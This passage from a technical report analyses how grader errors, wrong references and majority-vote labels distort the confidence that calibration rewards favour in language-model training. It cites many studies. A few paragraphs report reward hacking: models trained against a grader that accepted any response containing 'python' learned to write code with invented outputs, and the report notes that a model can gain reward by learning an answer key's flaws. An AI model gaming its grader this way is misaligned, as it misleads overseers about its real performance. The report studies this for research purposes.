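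EVOUNA's own correctness labels record whether an answer agrees with the references. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers marked incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were factually wrong. These figures alone don't show that the labels mostly pull confidence down, because they are shares of the answers given each label, whereas n is a share of correct answers and f is a share of wrong ones. If the labels mark half of all answers correct, n is 24% and f is 5%, and the pull is mostly downward. If they mark 80% correct, n is 7% and f is 19%. Then p₀ is 0.72, and the labels raise the best confidence for every answer with less than a 72% chance of being right.

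### Language-model judges on other tasks

Gupta and Joshi conclude that language-model judges generally lean toward accepting answers. In the MATH-500 test by Cai and colleagues, a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Clear exceptions include Feng and colleagues' judges and a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Huang and colleagues had small general-purpose models judge mathematics answers with the reference answers provided, and at least 94% of the answers these judges accepted were right, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to accept.

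*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models' grades with existing labels on three sets of students' science answers. Average agreement, calculated separately for small and large models, was roughly 70% to 78%. These figures do not separate f from n, so the effect on confidence remains almost entirely open. If half the answers are correct and a judge is right 75% of the time, the stated confidence that scores best for an answer with a 95% chance of being right could be anywhere from 0.48, if all the judge's errors are rejections of correct answers, to 0.98, if they are all acceptances of wrong ones.

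Surface features of an answer that are unrelated to its correctness can also affect a language-model judge's grade. Judges' error rates change as the model they grade improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers went from accepting 32% of wrong answers to accepting 83% as the model producing them got stronger. Most published error rates come from a fixed set of answers, so they may not apply to a grader late in training.

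### Software tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how often weak tests accept faulty programs in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about a hundred tests per task. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

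The extra tests are sometimes wrong too. Zhang trained the model on 250 of the tasks, using the original tests as the reward, and then audited all 2,821 recorded programs that had earned a reward but failed the extra tests. Under written rules approved by a human adjudicator, 48% of these programs were actually wrong. Many of the others had failed because an extra test was faulty, used an input that the task did not allow, or assumed a different convention. The estimate fell from 69% to 48% over the course of the review. In two other model families, the shares were 45% and 63%.

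The 15.3% is a share of accepted programs, not of wrong ones, so it isn't f. Zhang's figures imply that the original tests accepted about 60% of programs during training. If 15% of those failed the extra tests and half of the failures were really wrong, f was about 10%. If all of the failures were wrong, f was nearly 20%. Both estimates assume that the original tests rejected no correct programs, which makes n zero and p₀ 1, so the original tests pull every confidence up.

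Zhang's preregistered main comparison was between training on the original tests and training on the extra ones, with five runs of 400 steps for each. The original tests were weaker and gave 8.4 percentage points more reward, but the resulting models were almost equally good on new tasks. The gap was 0.2 points, and its upper confidence bound of 0.75 was well inside the preregistered margin of 1.5. This fits the earlier calculation that a correctness reward is fairly robust to grading errors. The reward did not depend on stated confidence, so the experiment does not show how the same labels would affect stated confidence. The errors were concentrated in the 77 tasks where the first sample had revealed weak tests. On those tasks, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other 173.

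Larger programming benchmarks have the same weakness. Zhang cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. The share of ordinary wrong programs accepted could be much lower, because these figures count tasks and the auditors deliberately searched for wrong solutions that would pass. Gupta and Joshi report from the same audit that 61.9% of the repaired tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution, so the attempted repair replaced false positives with false negatives.

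### Wrong reference answers

Even a perfect comparison gives a wrong label if the reference is wrong. Feng and colleagues checked the references for 52 of their pilot questions and judged 38 lists acceptable, 11 partly wrong and 3 unresolved. One question asked where a river begins and ends, but its reference gave only the end. Gupta and Joshi collect figures from other datasets:

- In HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions were wrong.
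- In PRM800K, which contains human labels for individual steps of mathematical reasoning, about 20% of the labels were wrong.
- In a sample of questions to be translated into database queries, 62% had annotation errors.

These figures show that bad references are common, but they don't give values for f or n, because the audits used different standards and many annotation errors would not change the verdict on a given answer.

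Suppose 10% of references are wrong, the model is equally accurate on those questions and the rest, and the grader compares answers with references perfectly. The grader then rejects every correct answer to those questions, so n is 10%. It accepts a wrong answer only if that answer repeats the reference's mistake. If this is rare, f is close to zero and wrong references pull confidence down, as a strict checker does. The exception is an error that the model and the reference share, such as a popular misconception or an outdated fact. The model is then rewarded for high confidence in a wrong answer.

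Grading with formal proofs can also go wrong, because a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, and that statement may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five theorem-proving benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible faults. Some statements were trivially true, so a worthless proof would pass, and others could not be proved at all.

### What a 95% answer should state

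The table puts three of these graders through the formula. The values for the software tests use the rough estimate of 10% for f.

| True chance of being correct | Rule-based mathematics checker (f = 0, n = 0.104) | Language-model judge of facts (f = 0.027, n = 0.198) | Original MBPP tests (f ≈ 0.10, n ≈ 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

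For the language-model judge, the first entry is 0.95 × 0.802 + 0.05 × 0.027 = 0.76. At a true chance of 95%, each percentage point of n lowers the best confidence by 0.95 points, while each point of f raises it by 0.05. So false negatives cause almost all the hedging on answers that are probably right, and false positives matter mainly for answers that are probably wrong. The MBPP tests, for example, barely change the best confidence for an answer with a 95% chance of being right, but triple it for one with a 5% chance.

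A model trained on several subjects usually has a different grader for each. With these graders, if a mathematics answer and a program each had a 95% chance of being right, the model would earn the most reward by stating 85% confidence in the mathematics answer and 96% in the program.

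## What if errors depend on the question, or several answers are right?

Error rates also vary within a subject. A mathematics checker that rejects 10% of correct answers overall might reject almost none that are whole numbers but half of those that mix words with symbols. Menon and colleagues showed that the formula for m still holds for each answer, with the f and n for that question and wording. But when the rates differ between answers, the best confidences can rank the answers in the wrong order.

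### When a better answer earns a lower confidence

Suppose a grader never accepts a wrong answer but often rejects correct answers that are paraphrased. A model gives one answer as a long paraphrase and another in two words.

| Answer | True chance of being correct (p) | False-negative rate (n) | Best confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long paraphrase | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Short answer | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

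At these rates, the model scores highest by stating more confidence in a short answer with a 62% chance of being right than in a paraphrase that is certain to be right.

No single rescaling of confidence fixes this. If someone assumes an average n of 20% and divides every confidence by 0.80, the paraphrase gets 0.68 and the short answer gets 0.86, so the order is still wrong. Even a more elaborate rule fails if it uses only the stated confidence. A short answer with a 55% chance of being right also scores best at a stated confidence of 0.54, the same as the paraphrase, so the rule would give both the same corrected value. Telling them apart requires the error rates for each kind of answer.

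Menon and colleagues give conditions under which the order is preserved. The error rates must depend only on how likely the answer is to be right. Both must be highest when that likelihood is near even and fall as the answer becomes more clearly right or wrong, and n minus f must not increase as p increases. Menon and colleagues consider this kind of pattern reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on borderline cases. The paraphrase example breaks the conditions because the error rate depends on wording.

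They also show that a cutoff at one half stays in place, as it does with fixed rates, if each answer's f and n are equal and below one half. But the order of the answers by stated confidence can still reverse. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns the most at a stated confidence of 0.58 if both its error rates are 40%, while an answer with a 70% chance earns the most at 0.69 if both its rates are 2%.

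Difficulty can have the same effect as wording. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of a judge that works without reference answers. The judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter. If we ignore its false positives, a model would score best by stating 0.46 confidence in a hard answer with a 90% chance of being right, and 0.50 in an easy answer with a 50% chance. Models are usually less sure on hard problems, so most pairs of answers would probably stay in the same order of confidence. The reversals would affect the hard problems that a model can solve.

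### Rewarding a model for predicting the grader

These reversals happen only if the model can tell which answers the grader is likely to misjudge. The best confidence is the chance that the grader accepts the answer, given what the model can know. Errors that the model cannot foresee therefore average out, and the fixed-rate formula applies again.

Suppose every answer has a 90% chance of being right, and the grader errs only on the 10% of questions with wrong references, where it rejects every correct answer. If the model cannot tell which references are wrong, it does best by stating 0.81 every time, as it would with a fixed n of 10%. If it can tell, it does best by stating 0 on those questions and 0.90 on the rest, which improves its Brier score from 0.154 to 0.081.

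That improvement of 0.073 comes entirely from knowing the flaws in the answer key, because all the answers are equally likely to be right. Knowing how the grader errs can therefore improve the score nearly as much as knowing the subject. In an earlier example with a perfect grader, telling answers with a 90% chance of being right from answers with a 30% chance improved the score by 0.09.

Many real errors look predictable. In an example from Cai and colleagues, an exact-match checker rejected a model's answer of 0.028672 to a probability problem because the reference was written as 448/15625, although the two are equal. A model that has often seen decimals rejected could learn to expect this. Xu and colleagues found that differences in language were the main source of false negatives, particularly when the reference or the answer contained ordinary words. Errors also cluster by question.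 Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of this.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random grading errors, which depend only on whether the answer is right, from systematic ones, which depend on the question and the wording. A model can learn to avoid or trigger systematic errors, so their rates change during training. The researchers trained two models on decimal arithmetic with a grader that made chosen mistakes. When the grader rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect grader. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write code with invented outputs, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The reward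 in these experiments did not depend on stated confidence. If it had included a Brier term, a model would have maximized its reward by stating 100% confidence in any response containing "python", whether the answer was right or wrong.

A model trained with RLCR can respond to a predictable false negative by lowering its confidence or by changing its wording. Its expected reward at the best confidence is m², which is 0.29 for the long paraphrase and 0.47 for the short answer in the first example. If the model can put the content of the paraphrase into two words, m becomes 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88 and the reward rises to 0.78. Training then favours the better answer in its shorter form, and most of the distortion disappears. But when the better answer needs a qualification or an explanation, the model gets a higher expected reward for the short answer that is less likely to be right. This cannot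 happen when the error rates are fixed and J is positive.

### Questions with more than one defensible answer

So far, each answer has been either right or wrong, and the grader has sometimes mislabeled it, but some questions don't have a single right answer. For example, some informed people say there are seven continents and others say six, because they follow different conventions. Suppose 60% say seven and 40% say six. If a model has learned this split, the best confidence for it to state depends on how the grader gets its reference answer, even if the grader then compares answers perfectly.

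| Source of the reference | Best confidence in "seven" | Best confidence in "six" |
|---|---|---|
| One informed person, chosen at random | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Majority of three people, chosen at random | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Majority of all informed people | 1 | 0 |
| Both answers accepted | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows that even the number of annotators matters. The chance that a majority says "seven" is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.65 with three people, 0.68 with five, and about 0.98 with 101.

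In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove the result in the first row for a Brier reward and one randomly drawn label per item. They also tested it by training models to state the probability that people would prefer one chatbot response to another, using a Gemini model prompted with random personas to simulate the people. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained by reinforcement learning on 50,000 comparisons with one label each, had a mean squared error of 0.076 against the measured share of simulated people who preferred a given response. The same model fine-tuned on 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each had an error of 0.097. These results show that a model can learn how opinion divides even if each training item has only one simulated person's view. They don't show that single labels are better, because the two runs used different training methods, although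 the number of labels was equal.

Researchers who study disagreement mostly treat the population share as the right target, so they would count a confidence of 0.60 as correct and a confidence of 1 as a distortion. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that a classifier that reports exactly how people divide should count as perfectly calibrated, although it does not when measured against majority labels. The paper uses ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that reports the exact shares always ranks the majority label first, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only 75%. This gives it an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. A standard adjustment lowered the trained classifier's ECE to 0.03 but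 reduced its average distance from the human shares only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Another view is that each number in the table is correct for a different question. A confidence of 0.60 is the chance that a randomly chosen informed person would give this answer. With the majority label, the question is whether this is the most common answer, and when both answers are accepted, the question is whether it is an acceptable one. The scoring rule is proper in each case, and none of the labels is a mistake. On this view, 0.60 can also mislead, because someone who reads "seven, 60%" will probably infer a 40% chance of error, although "seven" is a standard answer.

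The second view is right about the scoring, but users still need a number that answers the question they have in mind. Which number that is depends on why people disagree:

- If they follow different conventions, as with continents, both answers are acceptable and a confidence of 1 in each is reasonable.
- If the question leaves something out, such as a date, each user probably means one particular reading. A confidence of 0.60 is then useful if 60% of the people who ask the question mean that reading.
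- If 40% of annotators are simply mistaken, their labels are grading errors. Stating 0.60 is then the same kind of hedging that a noisy grader causes, and the majority label is closer to the truth.

The majority label is hard to defend in the first two cases, because it assigns no confidence to an answer that is acceptable or that many users want.

The labels alone don't show whether the grader is making errors or several answers are right. A grader that wrongly rejects the only right answer 40% of the time produces the same mix of labels as one that perfectly compares the model's answer to the continents question with that of one randomly chosen person. Baan and colleagues describe separating real disagreement from noise as an important challenge, and they relied on ChaosNLI's strict annotation guidelines to rule out careless labelling. Feng and colleagues gave their annotators a separate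 label for answers that couldn't be judged because information was missing, such as an unstated point in time. Removing such questions from training would avoid rewarding an arbitrary confidence level, but it would also leave the model with no training on them.

### How majority votes make confidence too high

Majority votes push confidence toward the extremes instead of toward hedged values, as in the earlier example of a 70–30 split. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* measures this effect in classifiers, whose probabilities come from internal scores instead of a number the model writes in its answer. The main method it tests is temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. The probabilities become less extreme when T is above 1 and more extreme when it is below 1.

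In a small demonstration, annotators agreed on two clusters of points and split 70–30 on a third, which the majority vote always gave the same label. Fitting T to the majority labels gave 0.62, which sharpened the probabilities. ECE fell from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against those labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% against labels drawn from the annotators' actual split.

In the third cluster, the fit to the votes keeps improving as the probability of the majority class approaches 1, while the fit to the actual split is best at 0.70. The paper proves that if the classifier gives the majority class more probability than its real share, fitting to the votes selects a lower T than fitting to the split. It also shows, under simplifying assumptions, that the error grows with disagreement.

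The main experiments used two classifiers on each of four datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each sentence pair. The other two datasets are collections of skin images, for which the researchers simulated annotators, nine per image for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST. The table gives the ECE in percent for the first classifier on each dataset, measured against labels drawn from the distribution of annotators' labels.

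| Dataset | T fitted to majority votes | T fitted to one random annotation per item | Flexible adjustment fitted to the full split | T fitted to smoothed votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 4.29 | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| ChaosNLI | 10.55 | 2.82 | 2.57 | 4.16 |
| ISIC 2019 | 18.72 | 10.09 | 8.35 | 9.34 |
| DermaMNIST | 22.25 | 5.07 | 3.94 | 5.05 |

The first two columns use the same one-number adjustment and differ only in the labels. Replacing each vote with one randomly chosen annotation removed between 46% and 77% of the error in these four cases. Across all eight combinations of dataset and classifier, using one annotation per item came within 0.6 percentage points of fitting T to the full split. This agrees with the theory of proper scoring rules, because randomly drawn labels have the right average even though each one is all or nothing. More flexible adjustments did not help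 when fitted to votes. On ChaosNLI, one had an ECE of 11.55%, compared with 10.55% for plain temperature scaling.

The simplest remedy is therefore to keep the individual annotations rather than merging them into a vote. If only the votes are available, the method in the last column can be used instead. It mixes each vote with a uniform distribution, in proportion to the classifier's average uncertainty about the voted labels. This reduced the ECE by 9% to 77%, depending on the dataset and classifier. It worked least well with the second ISIC classifier, whose uncertainty was a poor guide to how much the annotators disagreed.

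The results for skin images are less certain than the others because the simulated annotators confuse classes at fixed rates, regardless of how clear each image is. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found the same direction of error in a smaller study of nine classifier-dataset pairs. Fitting T to single labels always gave a worse Brier score against the human shares than fitting it to those shares. The average gap was 0.079 for language and 0.003 for images. The comparison somewhat favours fitting to the shares because that fit used half of the test collection.

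These experiments adjusted classifiers that were already trained, so they don't show how much voted references would inflate a language model's stated confidence during reinforcement learning. The direction should be the same, because the confidence that earns the most reward is still the chance of matching the vote. Ordinary grading errors wouldn't reliably cancel the effect. If the reference for the continents question is always "seven" and the grader rejects 20% of matching answers, the best confidence in "seven" is 0.80, which is neither the share of people who give that answer nor the chance that it is acceptable.

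Collecting many labels for every item is expensive. In *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme propose asking each annotator for a probability instead of a category. With two or three such estimates per item, they ranked five language classifiers by calibration in the same order as with 100 categorical labels. For training, however, one randomly chosen annotation per item is enough to reward a model most when its confidence in an answer matches the share of the population that would choose it.

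### Training a model to list several answers

If a model gives only the answer "seven" with 60% confidence, we can't tell whether it puts the other 40% on "six" or has no idea what else the answer could be. Puri and colleagues train a model to give several different answers in one response, with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. The best confidence for each answer is still its chance of being marked correct. The reward rises with that chance, so the model does best by listing the answers most likely to be marked correct.

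They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to give three answers per question on three kinds of task. DDXPlus asks for possible diagnoses, and its references list several acceptable conditions for each patient. The modified HotpotQA has one reference answer per question but omits some of the information needed to find it. MBPP asks for short programs, which can be written correctly in many ways. They compared this model with one trained with ordinary RLCR to give a single answer, which they sampled three times.

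| Task and training | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, single answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus, three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA, single answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA, three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| MBPP, single answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
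| MBPP, three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

A model trained to give several answers found more correct answers on every task and used less than half as many tokens (word fragments), mostly because it reasoned once instead of three times. On DDXPlus, however, its top answer was right 12 percentage points less often. A doctor who wants a list of conditions to rule out would probably accept that, but someone who reads only the first answer would be worse off. On MBPP the top answer was much more accurate, though its confidence still differed from its accuracy by 37 points on average.

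The confidences in a list of answers can mean different things, depending on how the answers are graded. For the continents question, the best confidences are 0.60 and 0.40 if the reference answer comes from one randomly chosen person, and 1 and 1 if the grader accepts both answers. Puri and colleagues require the confidences to add up to no more than 1 when a question has a single reference answer, and drop this requirement when it has several.

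False positives can conflict with that limit. If one of three listed answers is certainly right and the other two are wrong, the best confidences add up to 3f + J. This sum is 1.10 for the balanced grader, which makes both kinds of error 10% of the time, and 1.38 for the lenient grader, which accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of correct ones. Exact matching largely avoids the conflict because its f is close to zero.

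Calibration of the top answer got worse only on HotpotQA, where the ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.31. Puri and colleagues traced this to the model's tendency to give three confidences that add up to exactly 1. The right answer appeared in fewer than 30% of the answer sets, so the total should have been well below 1 on most questions. Lower totals would have earned more reward, but the model did not learn to give them during training.

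## Do models trained on wrong labels become less confident?

In the closest published experiment, a model trained on partly wrong labels became much less confident, and its confidence fell slightly more than the theory predicts. That model outputs probabilities directly, whereas a language model writes its confidence as text. No published experiment appears to have added known grading errors to the reinforcement learning that teaches a language model to state its confidence. Many experiments have added such errors to training with a plain correctness reward, but they measure accuracy, which can stay high even when the errors would greatly change the best confidence to state.

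### A decision model trained on wrong labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that chooses between listed options. Given a customer's message and a list of departments, for example, it returns a probability for each department. A large language model wrote the 2,818 training messages and their labels. Khan and Misri replaced 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels with another option chosen at random, and trained the model on each version. In another run, they replaced 20% of the labels with an easily confused option, the wrong one that models trained on the original labels rated most probable. They tested every model on 1,065 new messages with unaltered labels.

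| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 |
| 20%, easily confused | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 |

Confidence here means the probability the model gives to the option it chooses. The model went from overconfident to underconfident in all four noisy runs.

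The run with 10% wrong labels shows most clearly that confidence can fall without accuracy falling too. Its mean confidence was 11 points lower than with the original labels, but its accuracy was almost the same. It disagreed with a clean model on 8.1% of the test messages, less than the 9.5% on which two clean models trained with different random seeds disagreed. ECE hardly changed, at 6.4% compared with 7.0%, because it doesn't distinguish confidence that is too high from confidence that is too low.

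Easily confused labels lowered mean confidence about as much as random labels did at the same rate. They left a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy only because they lowered accuracy more.

### How well the formula predicts the fall

The formula for m in the earlier sections covers labels that are either right or wrong. Olmin and Lindsten derive a version for any number of options. If a share w of the labels moves to another of K options at random, an option with a true chance g matches the label with probability

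(1 − w)g + w(1 − g)/(K − 1).

Most of Laya's test questions have three options. In the 20% run, the random draw replaced 548 labels, or 19.4%. With the clean model's mean confidence of 93.5%, the formula gives 0.806 × 0.935 + 0.194 × 0.065/2 = 0.76. The predictions below were calculated the same way for this report and do not come from Khan and Misri.

| Labels replaced at random | Observed mean confidence | Predicted from the clean model's confidence | Predicted if calibrated to the wrong labels |
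|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| 20% | 71% | 76% | 69% |
| 40% | 54% | 58% | 52% |

Confidence fell by three to five points more than predicted in the third column, probably because the clean model was already overconfident, which made 93.5% too high a starting point. The last column avoids this problem by starting from each noisy model's own accuracy. It gives the share of the model's answers that would match labels corrupted at the same rate, which would equal its mean confidence if it were calibrated to those labels. The observed mean confidence is only two to three points higher, so Laya ended up roughly calibrated to the labels it had trained on, as expected from the theory.

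These are averages over all the test messages, so they don't show that each confidence moved as the formula predicts. Each kind of noise also had only one run. However, the clean model's accuracy and ECE barely varied over four runs, and falls of 11 to 40 points are too large to be explained by differences between random seeds.

A more serious limitation is that wrong labels entered the process twice. Laya's training program sets aside a tenth of the training data for temperature scaling, and this portion contained the same share of wrong labels as the rest. The fall in confidence could therefore have come from training the network, from fitting the temperatures, or from both, and Khan and Misri ran no experiment to separate these effects. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accounts for label noise separately when training the network and when adjusting its confidence.

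Both steps fit probabilities to wrong labels, so the result supports the general theory whichever step caused the fall in confidence. It is weaker evidence about language models trained with a method such as RLCR, which has no temperature step. If the temperatures caused most of the fall, the experiment shows little about the effect of training itself.

The data are also artificial. A language model wrote both the training and test messages, and some of its labels may be wrong. An independent model labeled 3.5% of the test messages differently, which is too few to explain the larger shifts. Khan and Misri warn that human annotators make different mistakes from the simulated ones.

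### Wrong labels used to set a cutoff

Wrong labels can make a system more cautious even if nobody retrains the model. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) studies models that describe images. Its method splits a description into claims and asks the same model whether each one is true. It uses the probability of "Yes" as the claim's score and removes every claim that scores below a cutoff. If no claims remain, the system abstains. The method uses labelled claims from 400 calibration images to choose the lowest cutoff that keeps the average share of false claims safely below 10%.

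The researchers flipped some of the calibration labels at random, set the cutoff again and tested the result against the original labels. They used the model LLaVA-1.5 and averaged over 20 random draws.

| Calibration labels flipped | Cutoff | Abstention | Average share of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 25.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 53.5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 67.8% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 0.964 | 77.1% | under 0.1% |

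A short calculation shows why so few wrong labels had such a large effect. With 400 images, the method adds a safety margin of about 5.4 points, so the measured share of false claims must be 4.6% or less. If 15% of the labels are wrong, descriptions that contain only true claims still appear to be 15% false on average. Abstentions count as 0% false, so the system can describe at most 4.6/15, or 31%, of the images and must abstain on at least 69%.

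*SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models that judge which of two responses is better. With 20% of the calibration labels flipped, the system accepted almost no judgments in many of the settings tested.

In both experiments, the remaining errors became rarer, so the researchers regard extra caution as an acceptable failure, even though it makes the system withhold many correct answers. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also warn that systematic labelling errors could instead produce a cutoff that is too low. For example, if annotators often marked false claims as true, the measured share of false claims would be too small.

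In this experiment, the cutoff changed but the model's scores for the claims did not. The experiment therefore shows how wrong labels can affect a system's behaviour, but not how they affect confidence during training.

### Averaging over wrong labels or memorising them

The theory describes the confidence that scores best on average over many labels. A real model trains on a limited set of examples, often several times, and may memorise their labels instead of learning that confidence.

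Suppose a model answers 100 similar training questions correctly, but 10 of its answers are mislabelled as incorrect. If the model cannot tell the questions apart, it scores best by stating 90% confidence on all of them. If it can recognise each question, it scores better still by stating 100% on the 90 labelled correct and 0% on the 10 labelled incorrect. The wrong labels then make it completely certain that 10 correct answers are wrong, rather than making it hedge on the training questions.

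According to Olmin and Lindsten, a flexible model first approaches the hedged probabilities that the noisy labels imply, then moves away from them as it memorises individual examples. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits after replacing 30% or 50% of the labels. Within 500 passes through the data, the network matched nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, while its accuracy on clean test images declined.

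The order of the phases follows from how these networks learn. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that an example's influence on training depends on the difference between the predicted probability and the label. When the model in the example above states 90%, each of the 90 correct labels pulls the number up with a strength of 0.1, and each of the 10 wrong labels pulls it down with a strength of 0.9. The totals are equal, so a model that has to give the same number every time stays at 90%. But each wrong label pulls nine times as hard as a correct one, so a network that can find features that single out the mislabelled questions will eventually use them.

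The effect of memorisation on confidence on new questions is less clear. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) argues that a network that has memorised mixed labels for many similar examples will reproduce the mixture, so its predictions for such examples stay hedged. *ProSelfLC* (2022) tracked two image classifiers through training with several levels of label noise. Before the classifiers began to fit the wrong labels, their confidence was far below their accuracy on both training and test images. By the end of training, they were overconfident on mislabelled training images and underconfident on correctly labelled ones, while their confidence on test images was close to their accuracy.

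Laya's underconfidence resembles the early phase. Each run made only four passes through the data, which left the model little chance to memorise the wrong labels, although Khan and Misri did not measure how well it fitted them. Longer training might have given a different result.

In reinforcement learning, whether a model can memorise an error depends on where the error comes from. If a grader makes random mistakes, it sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects the same answer, and the model can only learn how often the answer is accepted. A wrong reference answer produces the same wrong verdict every time the question appears. A model that learns to repeat the wrong reference will always get the reward, so it does best to state 100% confidence.

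### Reinforcement learning with noisy graders

The noisy-verifier theory that Rad and colleagues published in January 2026 explains why a model can keep getting more accurate under a poor grader. On average, a correct response earns J more than a wrong one, so a positive J moves probability toward correct responses. In the simplest version of the theory, the probability b of a wrong response changes at the rate

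−ηJ[b(1 − b)]²/σ,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A smaller J slows the change, and a negative J reverses it.

The table shows the accuracy of the programming model after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs for each grader. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%. The last column applies the formula for m to an answer with a 95% chance of being right. These values are calculated, not measured, because the model never stated a confidence.

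| False-positive rate (f) | False-negative rate (n) | J | Accuracy after training | Best confidence for a 95% answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% | 0.51 |

The two graders with J = 0.3 led to similar accuracy, but for the same answer, one would reward a confidence of 29% and the other 99%. Accuracy depends mainly on J, while the confidence a grader rewards also depends on which kind of error it makes.

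Accuracy was still lower with noisy graders when these runs ended, but the runs were too short to test whether accuracy eventually catches up when J is positive. The theory also predicts a lasting gap if training penalizes moving away from the original model, as many training runs do.

Wrong reference answers are a harder test than random flips. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaced a share of the references with the model's most common wrong answer. The experiments mostly used 2,048 training questions and tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. With up to 30% wrong references, test accuracy stayed close to its level with correct references in most settings. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when 70% of the references were wrong. Llama models, and a Qwen model trained on the graph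 puzzles, did markedly worse once half were wrong.

Suppose one of the Qwen models had also been trained to state its confidence, using references that were wrong 70% of the time. If it could not tell which references were wrong, the best confidence for it to state in an answer certain to be right would have been 30%. This effect would not have been visible in its accuracy.

The Llama models may have responded differently. On mathematics, their training reward was nearly the same however many references were wrong, which suggests that they learned wrong references about as easily as right ones. Under a reward for calibration, such a model might become highly confident in memorised wrong answers instead of hedging. Rahman and colleagues link the ease of learning wrong references to weak preparation before reinforcement learning. After further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text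 and then on worked solutions with reasoning, a Llama model learned successfully with 70% of its references wrong.

Accuracy can rise even when the labels carry no information. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test problems, since it could complete more than half of the test set when given the first 60% of each problem's text. Random rewards have J = 0, so the best confidence would have been the same for every answer, right or wrong.

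### Why accuracy can survive when confidence does not

A correctness reward only needs to favour right answers over wrong ones. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so an acceptance rate that is too high or too low for all responses doesn't change which ones it reinforces. Stated confidence, however, is trained to match the acceptance rate itself, so the same error shifts it.

The difference is visible in how the expected reward changes as the model raises its stated confidence q. For the Brier reward, the slope is 2(m − q), which can be split into two parts:

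2(m − q) = 2J(p − q) + 2(f + n)(p₀ − q).

The term with J pulls confidence toward the true chance p, as a perfect grader would, but more weakly. The other term pulls it toward p₀, the value that the grader leaves unchanged. If the model already states the true chance, only the pull toward p₀ remains. For an answer with an honest confidence of 0.95, the slope is 2 × 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.95) = −0.18 with the balanced grader from the earlier examples and zero with a perfect grader. This split is an original derivation from the formula for m.

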